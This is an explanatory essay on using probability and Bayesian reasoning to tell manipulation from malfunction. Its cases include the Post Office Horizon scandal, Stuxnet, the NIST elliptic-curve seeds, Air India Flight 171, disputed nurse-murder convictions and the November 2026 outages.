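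The first of these reasons matters little for safety systems, because something really has gone wrong. Investigators can check the general claim by counting cases. It holds for airliner crashes and incidents in American laboratories, but not for retracted papers. The razor is therefore good advice in some fields and bad advice in others, depending on the base rate.

Even where people are too suspicious, a rule containing the word "never" can overcorrect. Suppose someone sees manipulation in 40% of failures when the true share is 20%. If he then follows the razor so strictly that he sees none, his estimate is still off by 20 percentage points, but in the other direction.

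Another argument for the razor is that it makes us more charitable. People who think their opponents have bad motives tend to be less cooperative and less tolerant, and the razor may stop them from thinking so. Ballantyne and Ditto find this uncertain too, because some people would rather be called wicked than stupid, and others treat stupidity as a moral failing. The argument also gives us a reason to behave as if a failure were ordinary, but no reason to believe that it was. That may still be a good reason to behave that way, because staff who expect accusations of sabotage will probably hide their mistakes, and then nobody can fix the flaws that caused them.

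The greatest danger of the razor is that dishonest people can exploit it. Ballantyne and Ditto suggest the motto such a person would follow: "Never admit to malice when stupidity will suffice." Someone who knows that investigators will accept any plausible story of incompetence has only to provide one. (The makers of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, went further and made sabotage look like equipment trouble.)

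The habit can also distort the base rates that people use to justify it. Suppose 20 of every 100 failures are deliberate, and 15 of those 20 look like incompetence. If investigators record all 15 as accidents, the recorded share of deliberate failures will be 5%, and the next investigator will start from 5% instead of 20%. Retraction notices misled Steen in this way in his earlier study. One remedy is to choose a few apparent accidents at random and investigate them thoroughly.

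Ballantyne and Ditto point out that people who follow the razor mistake stupidity for malice less often but malice for stupidity more often. An investigator needs better evidence to reduce both kinds of mistake.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 Britain's Post Office began using Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by subpostmasters. Horizon often showed shortfalls in their accounts. The Post Office held the subpostmasters responsible, made many of them make up the shortfalls, and prosecuted many for theft, fraud or false accounting.

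PLC Magazine's *Technology In Disputes* (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the 11 years before. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 140 convictions over those 17 years, which leaves about 760 to explain. Either subpostmasters suddenly became much less honest, or something about the new system caused the increase.

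The Post Office could have replied that better accounting would also cause a rise, because it catches more thieves. An investigator who took both explanations seriously would have checked the subpostmasters' bank accounts and spending before accusing anyone, since stolen money has to go somewhere, while a shortfall that exists only in the software leaves no money to find.

In effect, the Post Office's null hypothesis was that Horizon was sound, so a shortfall had to come from theft or a mistake at the counter. As with the gate whose stated failure rate was 1 in a billion, the case against people depended on assuming a serious flaw was almost impossible. If the Post Office had assumed ordinary imperfection instead, it would have had to look for a fault in Horizon first.

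A large group of subpostmasters sued the Post Office, which argued in the High Court that Horizon was "robust" and compared it to the systems that keep aircraft in the air (Collins, *Horizon IT trial has a focus on probability theory*). One piece of evidence put the chance of a bug occurring in a claimant's branch at about 2 in a million.

That figure can't show that the claimants were to blame, because they were not a random sample of subpostmasters. They went to court because their branches had shown shortfalls. The right comparison is between the probability that a bug would cause such a shortfall and the probability that this subpostmaster would steal the money or lose it by mistake, which may also be small.

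Software can be very reliable and still ruin many people. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 branches each produce 12 monthly accounts a year, and the software creates a false shortfall in 1 account in 2,000. It is right 99.95% of the time, so "robust" is a fair description. But it also creates 60 false shortfalls a year, more than the average number of Horizon convictions per year. If subpostmasters also caused 60 real shortfalls a year, there would be only a 50% chance that the subpostmaster had caused any given shortfall.

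Collins concludes that probability theory is of no use in such cases, and lists air accidents in which people first blamed the pilots but investigators later found a fault in the aircraft. He is right that no calculation could have identified those faults. But he chose accidents with surprising technical causes, so his list doesn't show how often pilots are wrongly blamed. The Post Office's mistake was to use the probability of the wrong thing.

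The subpostmasters won *Bates & Others v Post Office Ltd* in 2019. The court found that Horizon contained errors and defects that could cause apparent discrepancies in branch accounts, according to GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money resisting the claim. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

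The problem may have begun before Horizon. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that a 2024 review by the consultancy Kroll found that Capture, a system some branches used from 1992 to 2000, was probably faulty too. If so, some of the 90 earlier convictions may also be unsound, and the rise after 1999 is even harder to attribute to theft.

### Who must prove that a computer works?

The law in England and Wales came to make the same assumption as the Post Office. Under a 1984 Act, anyone using a statement from a computer as evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement. GRIP reports that in 1995 the Post Office told the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, that it would struggle to prosecute unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate. The Commission recommended repealing this rule in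 1997, and the Law Gazette says the Post Office "got its way".

Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was not. But the defendant has to find this evidence himself, and PLC Magazine points out that he often knows the least about the technology. For example, a subpostmaster who had never seen Horizon's error records could hardly use them to show a fault.

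The presumption also conflicts with the presumption of innocence, as the academic project Probable Futures argued in a submission to the Ministry. If a computer record is the only evidence that money is missing, a court that presumes the record is correct also presumes the loss, and the defendant then has to explain it.

Changing the rule alone might not have prevented the injustice. In the press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice attributed the wrongful convictions to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". If that is right, the case had two causes. Ordinary imperfection in the software produced the false shortfalls. But a trial is also a safety system, because it should prevent innocent people from being convicted, and people's deliberate choices helped it fail.

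Between January and April 2025, the Ministry asked for evidence on the presumption. It suggested limiting any reform to material that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and leaving out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the proposal after the government offered to change the rules of criminal procedure instead. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, complained that this left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place.

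In May 2026, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved draft changes to the rules on hearsay for ministers to discuss with members of the House of Lords. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) also record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. But *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made in June, did not change the hearsay rules, so the presumption itself remained in force.

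The committee's worry is reasonable, because many prosecutions use computer evidence and few defendants have any reason to dispute it. But Chakrabarti's proposal would have allowed courts to accept such evidence whenever nobody challenged it. Arbuthnot also listed countries with stricter rules, including France, Germany and India, and said that their criminal courts still functioned. If the prosecution had to prove its software sound only when a defendant disputed it, courts would probably avoid most of the extra work, and the burden of proof would fall on the party with access to the system.

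### When is manipulation probable enough to investigate?

An investigator can believe that a failure was probably ordinary and still have good reason to look for a culprit. Let p be the probability of manipulation, C the cost of a needless investigation, and L the loss from missing a real manipulation. If she investigates, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − p) × C. If she doesn't, it is p × L. She should investigate when the second is larger:

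p × L > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + L)

If missing a manipulation is 50 times as bad as investigating needlessly, the threshold for investigating is a 1/51, or about 2%, probability of manipulation. The probability for the gate is 0.6%, so she should not investigate. She should do so only if missing a manipulation is more than about 164 times as bad. But if the chance of an attempt were 1 in 100, the probability of manipulation would be 5.8%, well above the 2% threshold, although an accident would still be by far the best explanation.

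The formula assumes that an investigation always finds a real manipulation in time to prevent the loss, and it counts the cost of investigating only when there was nothing to find. If an investigation instead always costs C and succeeds with probability q, it is worth doing when p is greater than C / (q × L). With L at 50 times C and a 50% chance of success, the threshold rises to 4%.

Cheaper checks are justified at much lower probabilities of manipulation. If looking at the gate's entry log costs a twentieth as much as a full investigation, L is 1,000 times the cost of the check. Even if the log would reveal only half of all manipulations, the threshold is 0.2%, so the check is worth doing at 0.6%. If she then finds an unexplained entry that is ten times as likely under manipulation as under an accident, the probability rises to about 5.7%, which justifies the full investigation.

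The Thirlwall Inquiry applied similar reasoning to a hospital in Chester, England, where several babies died or collapsed while a nurse, Lucy Letby, was working. A jury later convicted her of murder. *Thirlwall Inquiry Report Published* (2026), a summary by Bond Turner, a law firm that represented families, reports the inquiry's September 2026 finding that senior managers failed to understand that concerns about possible deliberate harm should have led to immediate action to protect the babies. Some medical experts dispute the evidence behind the convictions, but managers did not need proof of murder to act. If another death would be at least 100 times as bad as needlessly taking a nurse off the ward, a 1% probability of deliberate harm is enough to justify removing her.

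Punishing someone requires a far higher probability of guilt than investigating them. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the same formula gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. A 5% probability of theft could therefore have justified the Post Office examining a branch's accounts, but not prosecuting the person who ran it.

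The result also depends on whose losses C and L include. When the Post Office prosecuted an innocent subpostmaster, the subpostmaster suffered most of the harm, so an official who counted only the organisation's own losses would have set the threshold much too low. Taxpayers have since paid for part of that harm. By 30 September 2026, the Horizon compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

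## What evidence can tell manipulation from malfunction if a manipulator would imitate a malfunction?

Evidence separates two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other. Suppose the investigator opens the gate from the earlier example and finds a worn spring. If an ordinary failure would certainly have involved a worn spring, and a manipulator would certainly have fitted one to hide what he did, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of manipulation stays at 0.6%. The spring is no reason to rule out manipulation, or to suspect it more, even though a clever saboteur would have left one.

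### When a search finds nothing

Few manipulators can hide everything, so even a search that finds nothing is usually some evidence against manipulation. Suppose in another case an investigator gives manipulation a 10% probability. She looks for tool marks, which she expects to find after 70% of manipulations and 2% of accidents. If she finds them, the probability of manipulation rises to about 80%. If she doesn't, it falls to about 3.3%.

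These figures have to balance. Let M be manipulation and E the discovery of tool marks. Then:

P(M) = P(M | E) × P(E) + P(M | not E) × P(not E)

She has an 8.8% chance of finding marks, so her probability after the search will average 0.088 × 0.795 + 0.912 × 0.033 = 0.10, the same as before it. If finding marks would raise the probability, finding none must therefore lower it. Someone who thinks tool marks would prove sabotage and clean metal would prove *professional* sabotage breaks this rule, because he would become more confident whatever the search found. He should have been more confident before it began.

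He is right that if somebody arranged the failure, the clean metal shows they were careful. But the search ruled out careless manipulators and barely changed the probability of a careful one, which rose from 3% (30% of the original 10%) to 3.3%.

A missing record is different from a missing tool mark, because the record should exist if nothing unusual happened. Suppose the gate's entry log is missing after 50% of manipulations and 5% of accidents. A missing log then favours manipulation by 10 to 1, and an intact log favours an accident by about 1.9 to 1 (95% divided by 50%). An investigator who would become more suspicious if the log were missing should therefore become less suspicious if it is intact.

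### Why imitation is seldom perfect

A manipulator can imitate a malfunction perfectly only if he knows what traces a real one leaves, including in records he may never have heard of. Similarly, a person who stages a burglary may break the window from the inside, leaving the glass in the garden.

Suppose a real malfunction would pass every check an investigator can make, while an imitation has a 90% chance of passing each one. If the checks are independent, an imitation has a 35% chance of passing ten of them, so ten clean results favour a malfunction by about 2.9 to 1. Thirty clean results would favour it by about 24 to 1. But the checks probably aren't independent, since someone skilled enough to pass the first nine will probably pass the tenth. A single check that the manipulator could not have prepared for, such as a record that another organisation keeps or a measurement with a different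 kind of instrument, may be stronger evidence than twenty that he could have prepared for.

### A network for a floodgate sensor

Floodgate operators depend on a sensor that measures the water level. If the sensor sends wrong readings, the gate may close and hold up ships, or open and let in a flood. An attacker could be falsifying the readings, or the sensor could have broken.

Researchers built a Bayesian network to help operators in the Netherlands tell whether a problem came from a faulty sensor or an attacker, because the two need different responses. A new sensor solves the problem if the old one was faulty. If an attacker is responsible, replacing the sensor only gives them more time, because they can falsify the new sensor's readings by the same route.

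A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities, one for every combination of the variables that point to it. This network has three layers:

- At the top are eight contributory factors. Five make an attack more probable: easy physical access to the sensor, easy access over the network, software in the sensor, firmware (built-in software) that nobody has updated, and no check that would reveal altered data. The other three make a technical failure more probable: poor maintenance, no shielding against electromagnetic interference, and a location exposed to storms, marine growth or passing ships.
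- In the middle is one variable, the main cause of the wrong readings, which is either an intentional attack or an accidental technical failure.
- At the bottom are observations and test results, such as whether a second sensor also gives wrong readings.

Eight yes-or-no factors have 256 combinations, far more than anyone can sensibly estimate one by one. The researchers therefore used a shortcut called a DeMorgan model, which assumes that each factor acts independently and needs only nine numbers. In its standard form, it is:

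P(attack) = [1 − (1 − leak) × product of (1 − v)] × product of (1 − d)

Here v is the strength of each attack factor present, and d is the strength of each failure factor present. The leak is the probability of an attack when none of the listed factors is present. In an invented example, the leak is 5%, easy physical access has a strength of 40% and easy network access has a strength of 50%. The probability of an attack is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 72%. If the sensor is also badly maintained, a failure factor with a strength of 60%, the probability falls to about 29%.

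The researchers had to get the probabilities from experts because reports of past failures were confidential and experts said there had been few attacks on Dutch water infrastructure, if any. Fourteen people with experience of industrial control systems first suggested the factors and tests, and five experts at a workshop saw nothing to change. Then ten experts on Dutch water infrastructure estimated the probabilities individually, and the researchers averaged their answers with equal weights. Four of the ten gave no usable answer to at least one question.

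The researchers tried the network on two illustrative scenarios. In the first, an outsider could not easily reach the sensor or its cable, maintenance was poor, the cable had deteriorated, and the sensor worked again after cleaning. The network gave technical failure as the most likely cause. In the second, maintenance was good and the location was sheltered, but an outsider could easily reach the sensor, and a second sensor was also wrong. The network gave an attack as the most likely cause.

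These results are reassuring but don't show much, because nearly all the evidence in each scenario pointed the same way. The researchers had no real floodgate to test the network on, no suitable Dutch test installation and no data on real incidents. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how much an operator should trust the network's answers.

An attacker imitating a failure could also weaken both tests. He could stop falsifying the readings once a technician had cleaned the sensor, or leave the second sensor alone. Suppose the second sensor is wrong in 60% of ordinary attacks and 10% of technical failures, a ratio of 6. If half of all attackers imitate a failure so well that the second sensor is wrong in only 10% of their attacks, the average for all attacks drops to 35% and the ratio to 3.5. The test is still useful, but the network will give it too much weight if the experts who supplied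 the probabilities didn't consider such attackers. An operator who is unsure can both replace the sensor and look for an intruder.

### Stuxnet

The makers of the Stuxnet worm tried to make sabotage look like malfunction on a large scale. The worm ran centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant at speeds that damaged them, while the operators saw normal readings. Centrifuges of that type often broke down anyway, so one more breakdown gave the staff little reason to suspect sabotage over bad parts or poor workmanship.

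The worm made the damage look like ordinary breakdowns and kept the displays normal, but its own code could still be found. Copies spread outside the plant, and in 2010 security researchers found one and worked out what it did. An ordinary malfunction doesn't produce a program that searches for one particular kind of equipment, changes how it runs and conceals the change. The code was therefore far more likely to exist if there had been manipulation than if there had been only a malfunction, while the broken centrifuges were about equally likely in either case.

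We can't easily tell how often manipulators disguise their work as malfunction, because we only know about the cases that somebody detected. That is a reason to set the prior for manipulation above zero, but not to treat every batch of broken machines as another Stuxnet.

### The seeds of the elliptic curves

People suspected for years that the US elliptic-curve standards had been manipulated, but the explanation now looks innocent. Elliptic curves are equations that computers use to sign data and secure connections. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of curves that each depend on a number called a seed. A computer *hashes* the seed, or scrambles it in a way nobody can practically reverse, and the result fixes part of the curve. This was meant to stop a designer from deliberately choosing a weak curve.

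But the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. If it knew of a secret weakness in a few rare curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced such a curve. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda relayed a rumour that the seeds were themselves hashes of English sentences. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who had picked them, died in 2023, and Valsorda offered a reward to anyone who could recover the sentences.

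In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that an internal version of its model Claude had found the real origin in under half an hour. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), the model guessed that the original software had used a common 1990s random number generator, and it compared 34 possible combinations with the published seeds. In several seeds, the top bits of each 32-bit block were always zero, a pattern that is typical of a generator called lrand48 and had a 1 in 5,810 chance of occurring by accident. If that figure doesn't already account for the 34 combinations tested, the chance that at least one would match by accident was closer to 1 in 170, so the clue was good but not yet conclusive.

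The model then reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to its starting point, which was the time on a computer's clock. The start times all fell between May 1997 and April 1998. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was candidate number 1,842 in a run that began on 16 August 1997. Valsorda has confirmed the result.

Enter.co's *Curvas ECDSA* reports that the recovered states reproduce all 160 bits of ten seeds. Even if the model had tried 34 generators, every second from 1970 to 2000 and 10,000 candidates from each start, it would have covered only about 3 × 10^14 of the roughly 10^48 possible 160-bit numbers. A given seed from some other source would have less than a 1 in 10^33 chance of being among them. An innocent explanation that reproduces the exact seed leaves almost nothing to adjust, unlike the stories people can invent to fit almost any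 suspicious fact.

An exact match shows that the seeds came from the generator. It doesn't quite show that nobody manipulated them, because the NSA could have tried one start time after another until it got a weak curve. Its chance of success would have depended on how many curves it could choose from. The table assumes a hypothetical weakness that affects one curve in a billion.

| What a manipulator could vary | Number of choices | Chance of finding a weak curve |
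| --- | --- | --- |
| The start time within those 12 months, taking the first valid curve | 31.5 million | 3% |
| The same, taking any of the first ten valid curves | 315 million | 27% |
| A sentence with ten words, each with ten alternatives | 10 billion | Over 99.99% |
| Any 160-bit seed | About 10^48 | Practically certain |

Suppose a manipulator was as likely as an innocent programmer to start with a clock and lrand48, but would have abandoned them if they didn't produce a weak curve. Under the assumption in the table's first row, finding that the seeds came from the clock favours innocence by about 32 to 1. The ratio is higher if the manipulator would normally have preferred a freer search. But if one curve in a million were weak, he could easily have found one among the start times, and the clock would hardly help distinguish manipulation from innocence. The table also shows that the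 rumoured sentence, had anyone found it, would have been much weaker evidence of innocence than the clock.

Another reason to doubt that the clock was a disguise is that the NSA did not point to it in a quarter of a century of suspicion. An innocent-looking process protects a manipulator only if people know about it. The designers of the rival Brainpool curves avoided the problem in 2005 by taking their seeds from the digits of pi and e, which anyone could check from the start.

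Some details remain unexplained, including the seed of the curve B-163 and the choice of base points (another part of the standard) for four other curves. Enter.co also reports that the software skipped some valid curves for unknown reasons, although Anthropic considers malicious selection implausible. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* reports instead that the published seed was always the first to give a valid curve. This difference matters because any freedom to skip curves moves the case from the table's first row towards the second.

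### Air India Flight 171

The investigation of Air India Flight 171 is still open. The aircraft, a Boeing 787, crashed just after leaving Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published a preliminary report a month later, which Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026) summarises. About three seconds after take-off, the fuel switches of both engines moved from RUN to CUTOFF, one second apart, and the engines lost power. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he had not. The pilots moved both switches back within 10 to 14 seconds and the engines began to restart, but the aircraft was too low to recover.

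The bureau found no evidence of a bird strike, bad weather, contaminated fuel or engine trouble before the cutoff, but it did not determine why the switches had moved. A pilot could have moved them on purpose or by mistake, and only the first would be deliberate manipulation. According to The Indian Express' *Air India crash probe still on* (2026), the main alternative explanation to pilot action is a major electrical or systems failure.

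The exchange between the pilots probably does little to separate these explanations. If a fault had cut off the fuel, one pilot might well have assumed that the other had done it, and the other would truthfully have denied it. A pilot who had moved the switches, whether on purpose or without realising, might also have denied it.

The fuel switches have a lock that should prevent them from moving by accident. In a passage of the preliminary report that AirInsight reproduces, the bureau notes a 2018 warning from the US regulator that some Boeing 737s had switches with the lock disengaged. The crashed aircraft had switches of a similar design. Air India had not made the inspections that the regulator suggested, because they were voluntary. However, the airline had replaced the throttle control module in 2019 and 2023, and Hindustan Times reports that nobody had recorded a defect in the fuel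 switches since 2023.

In February 2026 a pilot on a different Air India 787 reported that its left fuel switch slipped towards CUTOFF under light pressure. India's aviation regulator at first thought the crew had operated it incorrectly, but later ordered the manufacturer to examine it with the regulator's officers present, according to ETV Bharat's *Air India London Flight Issue* (2026). In July a minister told parliament that the examination had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism. Business Today's *Air India AI 171 crash* (2026) quotes him as adding that inspection of the complete thrust control module was still under way.

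Some newspaper reports, such as *No fuel switch defect found in AI-171 crash probe* (Goel, 2026), described this result as if the switch had come from the crashed aircraft. The mistake makes the test look far more informative than it was. Suppose a defective lock had caused the crash, and 1 in 20 switches in the fleet had the same defect. A test of a switch from another aircraft would find nothing 95% of the time, so a clean result would count against that explanation by only about 1.05 to 1. The ratio should be somewhat higher for this switch, because a pilot had complained about it.

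Data from the crashed aircraft could be much more useful. Financial Express' *AI 171 crash anniversary* (2026) explains that the engine control computers have memory separate from the flight recorder. That memory may show where the cutoff command came from and whether the signal was consistent with a hand moving the switches. This could distinguish a pilot's action from an electrical fault, but a deliberate movement and a mistaken one could leave the same electrical record.

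Investigators need evidence about intentions to tell manipulation from malfunction. Those studying the Air India crash have conducted a "psychological autopsy", a reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind, but The Express Tribune's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026) reports that their court filing did not identify the person or disclose any findings about the crash. A psychological autopsy is useful only if the signs it finds are rarer among pilots who never crashed an aircraft, because someone who already knows about a crash can easily mistake ordinary worries for warnings.

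The gaps in the public evidence are not a sign of concealment either. Indian rules forbid investigators to release cockpit voice recordings unless the government decides otherwise, so the public would probably not have heard this one whatever was on it. The bureau also told the Supreme Court that media stories blaming the pilots had made some witnesses "restrictive and non-responsive", according to The Indian Express' *Air India crash* (2026). The delay has an ordinary explanation too. Officials told The Indian Express in June 2026 that the detailed engine analysis was not yet complete.

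On 18 November 2026 the government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was almost finished, according to NDTV Profit (2026). On 30 November the Federation of Indian Pilots asked the bureau to examine an electrical failure on the same aircraft in January 2022. Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash* quotes its letter, which does not claim that the failure contributed to the crash. In early December the final report was still unpublished and had no release date, according to Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026). Until it is published, the base rate for deliberate airliner crashes can serve as a prior, but nobody outside the investigation has enough evidence to say confidently how far to move from it.

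## Does a run of coincidences, or the lack of any known fault, point to manipulation?

People who suspect manipulation but have little direct evidence often argue that so many bad things could not have happened together by chance, or that investigators have ruled out every fault, so the failure must have been deliberate. Arguments from coincidence helped send two women to prison for murders that probably never happened. Reasoning by elimination led the US Navy to blame a sailor for an explosion that killed him and 46 others.

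### Two deaths in one family

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost two baby sons, in 1996 and 1998. At her trial for murder in 1999, the paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of two natural cot deaths (sudden deaths of babies for which doctors can find no cause) in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. The jury convicted her.

The figure came from a study of infant deaths. According to Plus Magazine, the study estimated the risk of a cot death at about 1 in 8,500 for a baby in an affluent, non-smoking family with a mother over 26. The study calculated that if cot deaths in the same family had no link, the chance of two would be the square of this, or 1 in 73 million. But nobody had shown that they had no link. Brothers share genes and a home, so whatever put one baby at risk may have put the other at risk too. An official paper for Australia's Folbigg Inquiry, which examined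 another mother's convictions, cites an estimate by the mathematician Ray Hill that the risk is five to ten times greater for a second sibling.

The figure would have been misleading even if correct. It was the probability of two such deaths in a family if nobody had harmed the babies, and a jury could easily mistake it for the probability that nobody had harmed them. To judge the second probability, the jurors also needed to know how rarely parents murder two babies. NRICH's *Probability in Court*, a teaching page, puts this at 1 in 2 billion. If so, two cot deaths would be about 27 times as probable as two murders, even using Meadow's figure. But 1 in 2 billion is probably too low, because someone who has killed one baby is much more likely than other parents to kill another.

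Hill compared the two explanations more carefully. Cosmos reports his estimates that a baby had about a 1 in 1,300 chance of a cot death and a 1 in 21,700 chance of being a homicide victim, so the odds for a single death were 17 to 1 in favour of a cot death. For two deaths in one family, he put the odds at between 4.5 to 1 and 9 to 1 in favour of natural causes. *Simple Bayesian Problems*, a calculation made with his help, gives natural causes a probability of only about 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1.

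The answer depends heavily on how often a parent who has killed one baby kills the next. If a second cot death is five to ten times as likely as a first, two cot deaths affect between 1 in 340,000 and 1 in 170,000 families with two babies. Double murder would be just as common if between 6% and 13% of parents who killed one baby also killed the next. The true share is hard to measure, since a murder that doctors mistake for a cot death is not counted in the homicide statistics.

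Odds like these are only a starting point, which the medical evidence can then change. In Clark's case, a pathologist had withheld evidence that her second son had a bacterial infection. She had spent three years in prison by the time this came out and she was freed.

### Lucia de Berk

In 2003 a Dutch court convicted Lucia de Berk, a paediatric nurse in The Hague, of four murders and three attempted murders. In 2004 an appeal court raised the number of murders to seven. Henk Elffers, a law psychologist who advised the court on statistics, had calculated that an innocent nurse had a 1 in 342 million chance of being on duty for as many deaths and resuscitations as she was.

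Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) point out in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case* that he assumed every nurse was equally likely to experience an incident on any given shift. He also calculated a p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme by chance alone) for each of the three wards where she had worked and multiplied them together. With enough wards, this method makes anyone look guilty. A nurse with a perfectly average record would have a p-value of about 0.5 on each ward, so the product would be about 1 in 8 for three wards and 1 in a million for 20.

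Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, used the same data but allowed for innocent differences in how many incidents nurses experience, and got 1 in 49. *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007) recalculates the figure with corrected data and the three wards combined. The figures below allow for the fact that any of 27 nurses could have had such a run.

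| Data | Wards multiplied | Wards combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original: 14 incidents on her shifts, 13 on other shifts | 1 in 342 million | 1 in 141,000 |
| Corrected: 6 on her shifts, 14 on other shifts | 1 in 688 | About 1 in 2 |

The paper describes the last result as 1 in 1.6 nurses, but 1/1.6 is the number of nurses out of 27 expected to have such a record by chance. The chance that at least one of them would have such a record is about 46%.

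The original data were wrong partly because of how experts chose the incidents. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) reports that several medical experts classified some incidents as suspicious explicitly because de Berk was present. Suppose an innocent nurse is on duty for 10 of a ward's 40 deaths. If experts call half of those 10 suspicious because she was there, but only a tenth of the other 30, she will have been present at five of the eight deaths called suspicious.

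She might also have seen more deaths than her colleagues for innocent reasons. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, note that a conscientious nurse checks her patients more often, so she finds deaths during her shift that a worse nurse would leave for the next shift to find. Managers had also begun moving babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to her ward at about the time deaths there increased. The toxicological evidence in the case that had started the investigation eventually collapsed, and a court acquitted her in 2010.

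### What a cluster can show

Green and colleagues wrote guidance for the Royal Statistical Society to help courts and investigators with clusters of hospital deaths. They point out that a 1-in-10-million coincidence is almost bound to happen to one of the world's many millions of medical workers. Investigators who notice a worker because of such a coincidence can't then treat it as though it had happened to someone they picked at random.

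They put the prior odds that a given medical worker is a serial killer at around one in millions. If the prior odds are 1 to 5 million, and a cluster of deaths is a million times as probable under murder as under chance, the odds are still 5 to 1 against murder. The true prior may be somewhat higher, because nobody can count the killers who were never caught.

A cluster is still a good reason to look for other evidence. Other doctors noticed that an unusual number of patients of Harold Shipman, an English doctor, were dying, but the first police investigation, in 1998, found too little evidence to charge him. The police then learned that someone had altered patients' wills in his favour, and found that he had falsified medical records to make healthy patients seem ill. In 2000 a jury convicted him of 15 murders. If evidence like this is 1,000 times as probable if the doctor murdered his patients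 as if he didn't, it turns odds of 5 to 1 against murder into 200 to 1 in favour.

Even when chance is ruled out, the cause may not be murder. A nurse may, for example, get the sickest patients. In 1988 an American nurse, Jane Bolding, stood trial after 57 cardiac arrests among her patients, when no other nurse had had more than five in a comparable period. An expert put the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the prosecution had shown little more than that she was there.

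Investigators have sometimes found such causes only much later. In Toronto, after suspicion had fallen on a nurse, they discovered that new latex products in feeding tubes and bottles could have caused a cluster of baby deaths. On a ward in England, a statistician identified the date when deaths had begun to rise, and a specialist in newborn babies recognised that the ward had changed its supplier of milk formula on that date. Green and colleagues recommend temporarily hiding potentially biasing facts from some people involved in an investigation. For example, an expert who doesn't know which nurse was on duty can't call a death suspicious because of her.

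### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, a series of computer failures made many people suspect a coordinated attack. Microsoft's email and office software went down first. Two days later a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours. United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had failures on the 16th, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had them on the 17th. Senator Josh Hawley said that if this was a coincidence, it was "like the greatest coincidence in the history of the world", according to Financial Express' *America’s week of cascading tech outages & blackout rumours*.

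TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) cites an analysis by the researcher Rohit Krishnan, who found that this run of outages was likely the worst since August 2013. It was therefore probably not the worst in 14 years. People also drew up the list of outages after the event, so they could choose which failures to include and when the run began.

In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the government and the companies maintained there was no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. Such early denials are weak evidence. Marcus Rogers, a computer forensics expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), asked how companies that did not yet know the cause could know it wasn't an attack.

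A detailed account of a fault is better evidence. On 1 December the FAA's head told Congress that a technician had failed to install a router in Arkansas in October. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), the technician returned on 13 November and forced the installation through, although a flaw in a fibre-optic line was preventing the router from configuring properly. This set off a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network. The analysis was still preliminary, but a saboteur would have had little control over the flawed line, the failed first attempt and the technician's decision to carry on.

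The failures may also have had an indirect common cause. AI tools have been finding many security flaws, and organisations are hurrying to patch them, but patching can itself break things. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such patching. The evidence is much weaker in the other cases. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a fix it had begun deploying in the summer, and the FAA was replacing old copper wiring.

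Even a weak common cause can make a cluster far more likely. In an invented example, large organisations together average one major outage every two weeks. If outages are independent, a week with six or more would occur about once in 1,350 years. But if a wave of urgent updates raises the average to three in one week of each year, such a week would occur about once every 12 years.

The items on the list don't have to share one explanation, either. Grantham-Philips and colleagues also report, citing an unnamed source, that a cyberattack breached an unclassified CIA system. That attack was deliberate, but it doesn't make sabotage of the FAA's router much more likely.

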